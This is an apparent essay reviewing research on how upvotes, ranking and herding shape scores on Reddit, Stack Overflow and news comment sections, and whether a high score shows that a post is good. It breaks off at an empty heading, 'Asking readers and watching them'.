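*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on early votes at an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* gives the details. Over five months, the researchers upvoted 4,049 new comments, downvoted 1,942 and left 95,290 alone. Users then cast 308,515 votes on these comments. After an artificial upvote, the next vote was 32 per cent more likely to be positive, and final scores were 25 per cent higher on average.

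An artificial downvote also made the next voter more likely to upvote, perhaps to correct a vote that seemed unfair. Other users responded with more downvotes. According to the *Science* paper on social influence bias (Taylor, 2013), these two reactions cancelled out, so the downvote had no lasting effect on the average score.

The 25 per cent increase came partly from extra voting. Both kinds of artificial vote drew attention to a comment and led more people to vote on it. Upvotes outnumbered downvotes on the site by about two to one, so extra voting would have raised scores even if nobody's opinion had changed. But the researchers also followed the same users over time and found that groups of users upvoted a larger or smaller share of comments depending on the artificial vote. They found little sign that the artificial votes attracted different kinds of voters. Taylor concluded that changes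 of opinion explained at least part of the effect. Herding was strongest in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society.

Glenski and Weninger ran two similar trials on Reddit in 2013 and 2014, one on posts and one on comments. Every two minutes, a program picked a new item and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. It cast some votes immediately and delayed others by up to an hour. The researchers recorded each item's score after four days and subtracted their own vote.

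| Trial | Items | Effect of an upvote on the average score | Effect of a downvote on the average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comments on the unnamed site | 101,281 | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Posts on Reddit | 93,019 | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Comments on Reddit | 96,486 | No significant effect | −37.4% |

Glenski and Weninger give the size of the comment trial as 128,316 in the introduction and 96,486 in the methods section. The smaller figure is almost certainly right, because it equals the sum of the three groups (35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted comments and 28,952 controls). The larger figure is exactly 31,830 higher, so Glenski and Weninger seem to have counted the downvoted comments twice in the introduction.

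The unequal group sizes suggest a more serious problem. Each comment was supposed to have an equal chance of being assigned to any group, which should have put about 32,000 in each. But the upvoted and control groups differed by nearly 7,000 comments, which is far too many to be chance. Something must have affected which comments entered or stayed in each group, so the comment results are less reliable than the post results, where the groups were almost equal.

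The averages are also a poor guide to a typical post, because most Reddit posts end up with a score of 2 or less and a few reach the thousands. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report on the post trial, found that an upvote left the median score unchanged, while a downvote lowered it from 2 to 1. But an upvoted post was 24.6 per cent more likely than a control post to reach 2,000. The 11 per cent average gain therefore comes largely from a small number of posts that did very well.

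### Why downvotes did more damage on Reddit

The most likely reason is that the two sites ordered comments differently. According to Glenski and Weninger, the unnamed site listed comments by recency. A downvote there lowered a comment's score but didn't move the comment, so people could still see it and correct the score. Reddit ranks comments by their votes and by default displays only the top 200 in a thread. In a busy thread, a single downvote might hide a new comment from the people who would have upvoted it.

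If this is right, the experiment on the unnamed site mainly measured herding, while the Reddit trials measured herding and exposure together. Glenski and Weninger didn't record where each comment stood in its thread, so they couldn't check whether the comments whose scores fell most were the ones that dropped out of view. In their earlier report, they had called the reason for the disagreement unclear.

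Another difference is that users of the unnamed site could have friends there, who might have defended their comments. Timing is a less promising explanation. The votes on the unnamed site came immediately, while many of those on Reddit came later, when they had less effect. This should have made the damage on Reddit smaller.

### Eight histories of the same songs

An experiment can separate herding from exposure only if it changes the displayed numbers without changing the order of the items. The Music Lab, a website where people could listen to and download songs, came close to this. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported two experiments there with 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers. Each experiment used 48 songs by unknown bands.

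The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine "worlds". In one, nobody could see what other people had downloaded. In the other eight, participants saw how many times people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads, so the researchers could compare how downloads developed in eight separate worlds from the same starting point.

In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random order, so a song's position didn't depend on its download count. Downloads were still more unequal in all eight worlds with visible counts than in the world without them. In the second experiment, the eight worlds listed songs from most to least downloaded, and inequality increased further. The layout also changed from a grid to a single column, so the ranking may not explain the whole increase.

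The same song could succeed in one world and fail in another. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the world without visible counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Each of the eight worlds with visible counts had only about 700 participants, and with a larger audience luck might have mattered somewhat less, or more.

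Stoddard cites a later analysis of the same data, by Krumme and colleagues, which found that download counts affected which songs people chose to play but not how likely they were to download a song after playing it. The counts mostly changed what people listened to rather than what they liked. A displayed number can therefore affect exposure even when the order is random, at least for songs, which people have to choose before they can judge. A short comment is different because most people will have read it before they decide whether to skip it.

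In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' displayed popularity, so the least popular appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not last throughout the market.

### How a vote affects the author

Wachs and colleagues studied 22,856 Stack Overflow users and their questions, upvoting some of the questions at random. Four weeks later, questions in the control group averaged 75 views, and upvoted questions averaged about 12 more. Among questions that had no answer at the start, an upvote raised the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points.

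The upvotes also made askers more active. Within four weeks, 28.8 per cent of those who had received an upvote asked another question, compared with 27.1 per cent of the control group, a relative increase of 6.3 per cent. The share who answered somebody else's question was 18.4 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent, a relative increase of 12.9 per cent. A second upvote had no detectable extra effect.

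Exposure caused some of this change in behaviour. Upvoted questions were more likely to get an answer, and people who received one were more likely to answer other people's questions later. The researchers estimated that exposure could explain at most about 20 per cent of the effect on asking questions, but perhaps two-thirds of the effect on answering them.

About a third of the intended sample was missing at the end, mostly because questions had disappeared from the site. The losses were somewhat greater in the control group. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about the missing questions, the overall effects on asking and on answering could each be zero, although the effect of a single upvote remains positive. The trial didn't measure the quality of the authors' later contributions, but it does suggest that voters influence who keeps contributing, and therefore which posts are there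 to vote on later.

### The advantage of arriving first

An early comment has more time to collect votes. Suppose one comment arrives every hour for ten hours, and after each arrival one reader upvotes one of the comments posted so far at random. On average, the oldest comment gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 upvotes, or about 2.9, while the newest gets 0.1. This gap appears even if the comments are all equally good and no reader copies earlier votes.

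*Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (Ye, Grogan and colleagues, 2024) looked for this advantage in 11 Reddit groups where people seek help with their mental health. The researchers collected 96,123 posts and about 3.16 million direct replies. They had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including relevance, clarity, empathy and practical suggestions, and averaged the ratings.

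Replies from the first half hour had lower ratings than those from the next half hour, yet the earliest replies to a post tended to get the most upvotes. Ye and colleagues simulated voters who arrived at a steady rate and chose at random among the replies available. The simulated votes also favoured early replies, but less strongly than the real votes did. The researchers think the difference arises because early replies also tend to rank higher on the page, where voters pay more attention.

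Part of this advantage comes from a rule that would be easy to change: when replies have the same number of upvotes, Reddit puts the earlier one first. Under this rule, the top tenth of replies to a post had a lower average rating than the next tenth. When the researchers broke ties at random instead, the top tenth had the higher average rating. They used the final vote totals, so they didn't test how random tie-breaking would have affected voting.

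The ratings don't show which replies were best, because the seven qualities didn't include factual accuracy or speed. Someone in distress may have good reason to value a quick reply over a more polished one that arrives hours later, and some of the early upvotes may have rewarded speed. The tie-breaking result is harder to explain this way, because it compares replies that voters had treated equally.

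Visibility may matter even more on Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between a post's upvotes and its length (0.063) or whether it contained a link (0.018), but a stronger correlation with its number of comments (0.317). The researchers think early upvotes gave a post a better place in the feed, which brought comments and then more upvotes. However, length and links are crude measures of content, and 97.3 per cent of the comments on the site had no upvotes.

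### Estimating the score at equal exposure

Outsiders usually can't see how many people viewed an item, but they can often see where it ranked and how quickly it gained votes. Stoddard used this information to estimate an article's "quality", which he defined as the score it would get if every article were shown to the same number of randomly chosen users, with scores and comment counts hidden.

He recorded the position and votes of articles on Hacker News and in five subreddits every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. His model predicts how many votes an article will get in the next ten minutes:

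expected votes = exp(position effect + article quality + a × age + b × log(current score))

The exponential function, exp, turns the sum into a product, so a better position multiplies an article's votes. The number a accounts for articles losing appeal as they age, and b accounts for herding on the displayed score. Articles move up and down the page, so the model can compare the same article in different positions and different articles in the same position.

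Suppose an article typically gets ten times as many votes in position 1 as in position 30. If article A gets 20 votes in position 1 and article B gets 5 in position 30, we would expect B to get 50 in position 1. B is therefore the better article in Stoddard's sense, although it got fewer votes. For Reddit, he also multiplied the estimated voting rate by the share of upvotes minus the share of downvotes.

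The Music Lab allowed a rare check on the method, because in one of its worlds people voted without seeing the counts. Stoddard fitted a version of his model to the eight worlds with visible counts and used it to predict downloads in the ninth. The predictions were about 10 per cent too low but explained 80 per cent of the variation between songs.

On the real sites, the correlation between articles' ranks by estimated quality and their ranks by score ranged from 0.54 in Reddit's world news subreddit to 0.80 on Hacker News, where 1 means identical rankings. Stoddard concluded that popularity was a better guide to quality than the Music Lab results had led him to expect. Some of this agreement arises because the quality estimates come from the same votes that make up the score. In two of the subreddits, he also had to drop the adjustment for herding, because the model with that adjustment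 implied that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50.

The bigger limitation is that the method needs votes. People submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking. Stoddard left out articles with too few observations, and some of those articles were probably good. He cites Eric Gilbert's earlier finding that more than half of the popular images on Reddit had been submitted before and ignored.

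*Beyond Exchangeability* (Lee, Jin and Mimno, 2016) presents a similar model for answers and product reviews, the Chinese Voting Process. In this model, a user first picks an answer to evaluate, with a probability that depends on the answer's rank on the page. The user then votes it up or down, with a probability that depends on the answer's underlying quality, its proportions of positive and negative votes so far, and its length compared with the other answers.

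In this model, the order of the votes matters. An answer that gets three upvotes and then three downvotes has a score of 0, and so does one that gets the three downvotes first. The model assigns the second answer a higher quality because its later voters approved of it despite seeing that earlier voters had not.

Lee and colleagues applied the model to reviews of 363 Amazon products and to 82 Stack Exchange forums. Amazon users were the most drawn to reviews near the top of the page but the least likely to vote with the majority. Users of the forum for theoretical computer science were less influenced by position but tended to vote with the majority. So a community can be sensitive to rank without being especially prone to herding, and vice versa. Voting with the majority is an imperfect measure of herding, however, because it also rises when voters independently recognize a good answer.

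The researchers checked their quality estimates by using software to measure how positive the comments under each answer were. The positivity of the comments matched the estimated quality more closely than the answer's position on the site. But comments, like votes, record people's reactions, and they don't show whether the answers were correct.

A score corrected for exposure and herding still estimates how much an article appeals to people, which can differ from how accurate it is. Suppose 5 per cent of viewers would upvote an exciting but false article, 1 per cent would upvote a dull but accurate one, and nobody would downvote either. If 1,000 people see the false article and 10,000 see the accurate one, the false article scores 50 and the accurate one scores 100. If 10,000 people see each, the false article scores 500 and the accurate one still scores 100. Correcting for exposure therefore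 puts the false article on top.

### When seeing other people's votes helps

In *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) objected to defining quality as popularity among people who vote privately. That definition assumes that whatever the crowd prefers is best, and it rules out the possibility that people choose better when they can see each other's votes. They instead measured quality by how much people learned.

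One experiment used two short online courses, one on programming and one on styles of art, with paid workers as students. For each lesson, ten people answered questions and explained their answers, and others then upvoted the explanations they thought were good. In each course, one group of 25 voters saw the explanations in random order with no vote counts. Three other groups of 25 saw the running totals, with the explanations sorted by upvotes. For each group, about 100 new students then studied the two explanations its voters had ranked highest and took a test.

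Students reported learning more from explanations chosen with visible votes than from those chosen with hidden votes (p < 0.001). Test scores were also higher on average with the visible-vote explanations, but this difference could be due to chance. Professors who graded the explanations saw no clear difference between the two sets. The experiment is therefore good evidence that visible voting selected explanations students felt they learned more from, but only weak evidence that they did learn more.

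Visible votes could save effort, because a ranking lets later voters focus on the explanations that earlier voters found promising instead of reading all ten carefully. In the art course, votes were more concentrated on a few explanations when the totals were visible, which fits this idea. But each course had only one group with hidden votes, so an unlucky choice by those 25 people could account for some of the difference.

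The experiment also changed the order of the explanations and the display of vote counts at the same time, so either could have produced the benefit. If the order did, a site could keep ranking contributions by votes but hide the totals, which would direct readers to promising answers without telling them what other people thought.

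## How a community's norms enter the score

A score corrected for exposure and herding still reflects the tastes of the people who voted. Most of them chose to join the forum, and they have learned from each other what belongs there. A joke that earns hundreds of upvotes in one forum may break the rules of another.

### What 80 communities rewarded

Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, looked for the values behind high scores in 80 popular subreddits. They collected 16,000 comments, 100 from each subreddit for 2016 and 100 for 2022, all with scores in the top 5 per cent for their subreddit. They gave GPT-4o, an AI model, each comment and the one it replied to, and asked for up to three keywords explaining why people had upvoted it. After merging similar keywords, they had 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022.

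| Value | Communities in 2016 | Communities in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humour | 80 | 79 |
| Relatability | 77 | 75 |
| Concision | 80 | Between 20 and 60 |
| Prosocial behaviour, such as politeness and compassion | 56 | 49 |
| Nostalgia | 53 | 27 |
| Accuracy | At most 20 | Between 20 and 60 |

Humour and relatability were the only values that appeared in almost every community in both years. Humour was absent only from r/legaladvice in 2022. Accuracy reached the middle range only in 2022.

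This doesn't show that most communities are indifferent to accuracy. A model that reads a comment and the one before it can often tell that the comment is a joke, but can't easily tell whether its facts are right. Some of the forums, such as r/aww, which is for pictures of cute animals, also involve few factual claims.

Two people checked the model's keywords on 160 of the comments from 2022 and judged that 77 per cent of the values were present. They disagreed most about "relatable", one of the two values found nearly everywhere. The bigger problem is that the model was given only high-scoring comments. If half of all comments on Reddit are jokes, half of the high-scoring ones will be jokes even if voters don't care about humour. The model could leave a comment without a value, but it did so for only 135 comments, most often because they contained offensive language.

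Moderators may also account for some of the differences between communities. Goyal and colleagues found no sign that r/legaladvice and r/science rewarded personal stories, and both forums have rules against them. But the researchers excluded comments that moderators had removed, so voters there may like personal stories but rarely see them.

A second test compared comments with high and low scores. For each subreddit and year, the researchers took up to 2,500 comments from the top 5 per cent and as many from the bottom 70 per cent. Software rated how supportive, agreeable and polite each comment was, and the researchers combined the ratings into one measure of prosociality. Among communities with a statistically significant result, more prosocial comments were less likely to have a high score in 76.3 per cent of communities in 2016 and 82 per cent in 2022. The published counts imply that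 these were 45 of 59 communities and 41 of 50, respectively. The strongest positive links between prosociality and high scores were in r/aww, r/pokemongo and r/science in 2016, and r/photoshopbattles in 2022.

High-scoring Reddit comments may look less prosocial because voters favour jokes, which is a more likely explanation than voters rewarding rudeness. The software rated fewer than 10 per cent of the humorous comments from 2016 as highly prosocial. If voters favour jokes, and jokes are seldom polite or supportive, this pattern will appear even if nobody rewards hostility.

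### How approved posts are written

*The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) studied posts instead of comments, using 11 million from 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. It compared posts in the top quarter of scores for their subreddit and month with posts in the bottom half. To separate the effect of language from that of the poster's reputation, it compared posts by people with similar histories and adjusted for the time of posting.

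The study reports its results as changes in odds. The last column below converts them for a post that would otherwise have a 25 per cent chance of a high score. Except in the last row, each change is an increase of one standard deviation.

| Feature of the post | Change in odds | New chance of a high score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invites broad discussion instead of asking for specific help | +43% | 32% |
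| Easier to read | +40% | 32% |
| Contains more questions | −29% | 19% |
| More toxic | −5% | 24% |
| More hedging, with words such as "maybe" | −3% | 24% |
| Comes from an account less than 90 days old | −6% | 24% |

Toxicity lowers a post's chances, which fits the idea that jokes rather than insults explain the earlier result. Clear writing helps readers, so voters are partly rewarding a kind of quality. The penalties for questions and hedging are harder to defend, because someone who needs specific help has to ask for it, and a careful writer says "maybe" when the evidence is uncertain. The penalty for hedging is small, though. All these effects are estimated from past posts rather than an experiment, so the estimates are correct only if no unmeasured difference between posts affects both the wording and the score.

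A post's language explains only part of its score. Given a high-scoring post and a lower-scoring one, a program trained on all 100 subreddits identified the higher-scoring post about 65 per cent of the time. Programs trained on a single subreddit averaged 73 per cent, so part of what voters reward varies from one subreddit to another.

Newcomers have to work out these local preferences for themselves. The researchers read the rules of five subreddits and found mostly restrictions, with almost no advice on writing a post that people would like. Clear writing raises newcomers' odds of a high score by 65 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for established users.

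A community can favour different posts when approval costs money. In 2020, Reddit users could vote on a post and could also pay to give it an award. Adverbs such as "very" slightly raised a post's odds of a high score but slightly lowered its odds of an award. A cheerful tone raised the odds of an award but made no clear difference to scores.

### Readers' votes and editors' picks

Some newspapers let readers vote on comments and also have staff choose the best ones. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (Böwing and Gildersleve, 2024) compared readers' votes with these choices at the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, using 1.2 million comments from September and October 2022. Staff and volunteers had pinned about 0.5 per cent of the comments to the top of the page.

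For each discussion, the researchers compared the pinned comments with an equal number of the most upvoted ones. They divided the number of comments on both lists by the number on at least one. If editors pin four comments and three are among the four most upvoted, the overlap is 3/5, or 60 per cent. The average overlap was 59.5 per cent when comments were ranked by upvotes and 54.8 per cent when they were ranked by net votes. Readers see pinned comments first and editors may notice popular ones, so the lists would probably overlap less if readers and editors chose independently.

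Editors and voters both preferred positive comments and comments by people with many followers. They differed more over style. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of a comment's vocabulary raised its odds of being an editors' pick by 73 per cent, but lowered its upvotes relative to its downvotes by 3 per cent. Addressing someone directly as "you" raised the odds of a pick by 24 per cent, but lowered upvotes relative to downvotes by 20 per cent.

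Readers and journalists agreed far less at the New York Times. Juarez Miro's 2022 study *The comment gap* compared 563 comments chosen by the newspaper with 400 chosen by readers, and found that the choices matched only 17.2 per cent of the time. Readers rewarded confrontational comments that took their side, while journalists preferred conciliatory, articulate and diverse ones.

The New York Times gives readers and moderators different tasks, so differences between their choices aren't good evidence that readers are poor judges. The newspaper's *The Comments Section* tells readers to recommend comments they "like or agree with", while moderators choose comments that show the breadth, depth and diversity of the conversation. Diversity is a property of a set of comments, so a moderator who has already picked two excellent comments making the same point has a reason to pass over a third. Readers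 don't have that reason because they vote on each comment separately.

### Votes and loyalty to the group

In a political forum, approving of a comment can also be a way of siding with the group. In *Upvoting Extremism* (2020), Gaudette and three colleagues studied r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump supporters that Reddit banned in 2020. They compared the 1,000 most upvoted comments of 2017 with 1,000 chosen at random. The top comments often portrayed Muslims and the political left as violent threats, and none dissented from the forum's main views. The researchers concluded that upvotes made extreme views seem normal and that downvotes kept challenges out of sight.

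The forum's rules could have produced much of this without any votes. Gaudette says they condoned anti-Muslim content. *Upvoting Extremism* (2018), an earlier presentation of the research, attributes the lack of dissent to rules against anti-Trump content. Voters can't upvote dissenting comments that moderators have removed. The study shows that members approved of hostility towards these groups, but it can't show how much the voting system added.

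*Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (Efstratiou, 2024) tested whether political communities give lower scores to members who also talk to the other side. The study covered four subreddits, from the far left to the far right. In each, Efstratiou identified members who had also posted or commented in r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Efstratiou then matched each of them with a similarly active member who hadn't taken part.

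| Subreddit | Average score, took part in r/changemyview | Average score, did not | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r/The_Donald | 6.54 | 7.54 | −13% |
| r/Conservative | 9.38 | 9.62 | −2% |
| r/SandersForPresident | 8.42 | 10.21 | −18% |
| r/ChapoTrapHouse (far left) | 12.25 | 13.29 | −8% |

Efstratiou's own percentages are slightly higher, from 2.53% to 19.22%, because Efstratiou divides each gap by the midpoint of the two scores. The gap in r/Conservative could be due to chance. All the effects are small by the usual statistical measures, and they come mostly from a few very popular comments. People who stayed out of r/changemyview were more likely to write those comments.

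Few voters would have known who had taken part in r/changemyview, so they were probably reacting to the comments themselves. Participants wrote longer, less hostile comments and linked to less one-sided news sources. Voters may have disliked how moderate the comments were, or they may just have preferred shorter ones. Either way, open-mindedness seems to have lowered scores only slightly.

Research on incivility is also mixed. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) cites one study in which audiences rewarded incivility as authentic or entertaining, and another in which they punished it for breaking norms.

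If votes mainly strengthened group loyalty, removing them should make political discussion less tribal. *Upvotes?* (Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff, 2023) examined 155 million comments from 55 political subreddits, nine of which had changed their voting buttons. Some moderators made the change because members were voting for what they liked instead of what suited the forum. The researchers compared each forum that changed its buttons with a similar one that kept them, measuring "demagogic" discussion, which oversimplifies issues and divides people into "us" and "them".

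Demagogic discussion fell when forums hid the downvote button, which fits the worry that downvotes punish dissent. It rose when some of those forums later hid the upvote button too. On r/Conservative, the share of comments making demagogic arguments went from 13 to 16 per cent after upvotes disappeared. So some form of approval may help keep discussion civil, even in a partisan forum. But the moderators decided when to make these changes, and whatever prompted them could also have changed the discussion. The researchers don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

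### From "they approve" to "it is good"

Someone who treats a high score as proof that a comment is good relies on an argument like this:

1. The comment has a high score.
2. If a comment has a high score, the community approves of it.
3. The community approves of it for reasons that bear on whether it is good.
4. The community is a competent judge of those reasons.
5. So the comment is good.

A high score is an imperfect sign of community approval, even apart from the effects of exposure and herding. Many members don't vote, and some voters are visitors from Reddit's front page who will never return. A forum's regulars may dislike a comment that thousands of visitors upvoted.

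Even if the regulars approve, they may do so for the wrong sort of reason. Some philosophers hold that to be valuable is to deserve a certain attitude, so a joke is funny if amusement is a fitting response to it. The difficulty for these "fitting-attitude" theories is that people can have good reasons for or against an attitude that have nothing to do with the value in question. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson discuss cruel jokes. Such a joke can be funny even when it would be wrong to laugh, perhaps because its target is in the room. The fallacy is to conclude that the joke isn't funny because laughing at it would be wrong.

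A member of a political forum may feel that upvoting an accurate criticism of their own candidate would be disloyal. Loyalty is a reason not to upvote the comment, and perhaps a good one during an election campaign, but it has no bearing on whether the criticism is accurate. If enough members vote this way, the comment gets a low score and other readers conclude that it was a bad one.

Upvotes are more prone to this problem than laughter is, because people give them for many reasons. Which reasons are relevant depends on what the reader wants to infer. For example, upvotes given for wit are strong evidence that a comment is funny, but they are not evidence that its facts are right.

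Irrelevant reasons for voting don't cancel out in a large crowd if the voters share them, just as shared mistakes don't. In a forum where everybody enjoys jokes or supports the same party, more voters only raise the scores of jokes or of posts that favor the party.

### Hume's qualified judges

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume accepted that beauty depends on how people respond to things, but denied that everyone's response is equally good evidence of it. He thought a good critic needs sound sense, the ability to notice fine details, practice, wide experience of comparable works and freedom from prejudice. He took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of such critics.

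He illustrated the point with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel that everyone expects to be excellent. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says the same about a taste of iron. People laugh at both men, but when the barrel is empty, they find an old key on a leather strap at the bottom. A vote among the group would have gone against the two men, although only they had tasted the leather and the iron.

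Newspaper editors probably have more practice than most readers, since they read and compare many comments every day. But some editors also fall short of Hume's other requirements, because a newspaper has its own interests and its staff have their own politics. Voters in a partisan forum do worst on freedom from prejudice. They may know the subject well but still be unable to judge a comment from the other side fairly.

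Hume thought a critic has to imagine being in a speech's audience, with its opinions and interests, to judge the speech. On this view, a good judge treats a comment in r/aww as a contribution to that forum and considers its norms. Hume also allowed that some differences in taste are nobody's fault. For example, a man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Likewise, members of one forum may like puns and members of another may like long stories without either group being wrong.

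Most people come to a forum for something they will enjoy, and they may not share the taste of the critics Hume describes. For a joke or a story, a score from people like themselves could well be a better guide than an expert's opinion. Shared taste doesn't help when a reader needs to know whether a medicine is safe, because the reader's tastes don't affect the answer.

### The relativist's reply

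A relativist about scores would say that nobody needs to make the claim criticized above. On this view, a score of 300 in r/Conservative means that people who vote there liked the comment. The relativist would add that other forums have their own standards, and that no neutral standard makes one forum's approval better than another's.

The first part is sensible as advice about reading scores. It doesn't infer quality from approval, and it explains why the same comment could score 300 in one forum and −50 in another with both counts correct. But many people use scores to infer more than approval. A programmer who copies the top answer on Stack Overflow wants code that works, and the answer's popularity is no help if the code is broken.

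People don't always apply the standards they accept when they vote. If a forum's members all believe that answers should cite sources, but they upvote an answer without sources because it is funny, the answer is popular but still bad by their own standards. So although the relativist could instead make the stronger claim that a high score makes a comment good by the community's own standards, that claim can be false.

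### Votes as moral verdicts

On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict in their lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each commenter gives a verdict, such as "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole). After 18 hours, software labels the post with the verdict in the highest-scoring comment. The votes that rank the comments therefore also select the forum's official answer to a moral question.

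People vote on comments, and a comment contains more than a verdict. Suppose 100 people read a post that has two replies, and nobody downvotes. Fifty-five think the author was wrong and upvote a plain reply that says so. The other 45 upvote a very funny reply that clears the author. If 20 of the 55 also upvote the funny reply because it made them laugh, it wins by 65 to 55, and the software labels the author "not the asshole" although most readers think otherwise. This example is plausible, given how often humour turned up in high-scoring comments. D'Arms and Jacobson describe the same problem, since being amused by a reply is no reason to think its verdict is right.

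The majority can also lose when there are no jokes. If each of the 55 upvotes only one comment, and their votes divide evenly among five replies that condemn the author, each reply gets 11 upvotes, while a single reply with the opposite verdict gets 45.

*The Language of Approval* suggests that this forum also has unusual tastes in posts. It was one of the ten subreddits where a program trained only on the subreddit's own posts most outperformed a general program at predicting high scores. The researchers think such forums may have distinctive topics or ways of telling a story. The result concerns which conflicts become popular, not which verdicts win, but it means the forum's best-known cases are probably not typical conflicts.

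Regular voters meet some of Hume's standards. They have practice and can make comparisons because they have read hundreds of disputes, and they rarely know anyone involved. But they hear only one side. An author who leaves out an insult, or mentions the other person's drinking in the first line, can prejudice even an impartial reader. More votes don't correct this, because every voter reads the same account.

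Relativism is most attractive here, since moral questions may have no correct answers. A relativist can read the label as "the voters here mostly wouldn't blame you", which is a modest claim and may be useful to someone who fears that their behaviour was outrageous. But this can't be what the commenters mean, because someone can coherently write "The forum cleared you, but you were wrong", which would be a contradiction if "wrong" meant only that the forum disapproved. The poster usually also has a larger question in mind, such as whether to apologize to a sister who has never visited the forum and has no reason to accept its standards.

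### When moderators overrule the votes

On r/AskHistorians, people ask questions about history and expect academic-level answers. Moderators remove even popular answers if they don't meet the forum's rules. According to *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (2023), the forum's libertarian founder set it up in 2011 with a hands-off approach, and a small community developed its own norm of detailed, thorough answers. As the forum grew, users began to upvote and spread Holocaust denial, denial of the genocide of American Indians, and the "Lost Cause" myth, which romanticizes the Confederacy's part in the American Civil War.

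The early members still held the same norms, but a larger crowd was now voting. This is awkward for a relativist who says that votes express the community's standards, because they would have to decide whether "the community" meant the people who had built the forum or the new voters as well. Either choice also leaves out facts that don't depend on any forum's standards, such as the fact that the Holocaust happened.

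Efstratiou cites interviews in which the forum's moderators said that visitors tend to upvote appealing answers that fit their biases, while more accurate answers get fewer upvotes. This is the moderators' impression, and they have an interest in believing it because they remove popular answers. But they also read the answers closely, including the removed ones that other people don't see.

The arrangement resembles Hume's in that people with relevant knowledge judge first. Voters then rank the remaining answers. A score of 200 on one of these answers still shows that readers liked it, but they chose among answers the moderators considered acceptable. A reader's confidence in the answer's accuracy should come mostly from the moderators.

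Strict moderation has drawbacks. Gilbert's *I run the world's largest historical outreach project* is a case study of how Reddit's design and culture affect the forum's volunteer moderators. Users often see the removals as censorship. Squirrell (2019), in *Platform dialectics*, found a similar problem in r/paleo, a diet forum, and r/nootropics, a forum about substances meant to improve thinking. Moderators in both forums tried to establish whom users could trust and how they should argue, and users responded in ways the moderators hadn't foreseen.

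Few of the recognized experts on r/AskHistorians specialize in women's history or the history of non-Western regions, because the forum draws them from its own users. The American Historical Association reports that most of those users are American men aged 18 to 35. A moderator with no training in a field may miss an error that a specialist would catch, or remove a good answer because it seems unfamiliar.

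History suits this kind of moderation because a moderator can ask for sources and check them. A moderator of r/AmItheAsshole could remove replies that were abusive or misread the story, but would have no comparable way to show that a verdict was mistaken. Even on r/AskHistorians, moderators control only part of what readers see, because users choose which questions to ask and upvote based on their own interests. The association quotes a description of the forum as probably having the internet's largest collection of random information about Hitler.

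## Whether high-scoring answers are more helpful

Programmers can run an answer's code to see whether it works, so programming sites should be among the best places to find out whether votes go to the most helpful answers. But to test this, researchers need a measure of helpfulness that doesn't come from the votes, and many studies don't have one.

### Using the score to measure helpfulness

*Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow* (Obaidi, Qengaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 59,398 answers to 3,323 popular questions about Android. It measured an answer's usefulness by its share of the total score of all the answers to the same question. If three answers score 60, 30 and 10, their usefulness is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With those scores, the first answer's usefulness is 0.6 even if none of the three solved the problem.

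The average usefulness in the study was 0.0559. Because the shares for each question add up to 1, the average must equal the number of questions divided by the number of answers (3,323/59,398), whether or not the answers are correct.

In the study, answers posted sooner after the question tended to get a larger share of the votes, with a correlation of −0.50 between delay and share. Answers by people with a high reputation also did well (0.41), and answers with more blocks of code did slightly better (0.26). Readability and emotional tone made almost no difference.

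Quick answers may score higher because their speed makes them more useful or because they have had longer to collect votes, and the study can't separate these explanations. Score and reputation are linked partly because upvotes on an answer raise its author's reputation. Obaidi and colleagues acknowledge that votes don't directly measure correctness or understanding. They recommend detailed explanations with code, which may well be good advice, but their evidence shows only that voters like such explanations.

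The Stanford Human Preferences dataset accounts for the head start that earlier comments get. It contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments on the same post and labels the higher-scoring comment in each pair as more helpful. Developers can use these labels to train AI models to write answers that people prefer. The dataset includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment came later. Suppose a reply from 9:00 has 20 points and a reply from 10:00 has 50. The second reply had less time to collect votes, so a head start can't explain its lead. If the scores were reversed, the dataset would leave the pair out.

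Other biases remain. A lucky early upvote may have moved the 10:00 reply up the page, or voters may have enjoyed a joke in it or shared its opinion. The rule also creates a new pattern in which the later reply wins every remaining pair. Phrases such as "as others have said" appear mostly in later replies, so a model trained on these pairs could learn to favour them even though they help nobody.

### Asking readers and watching them

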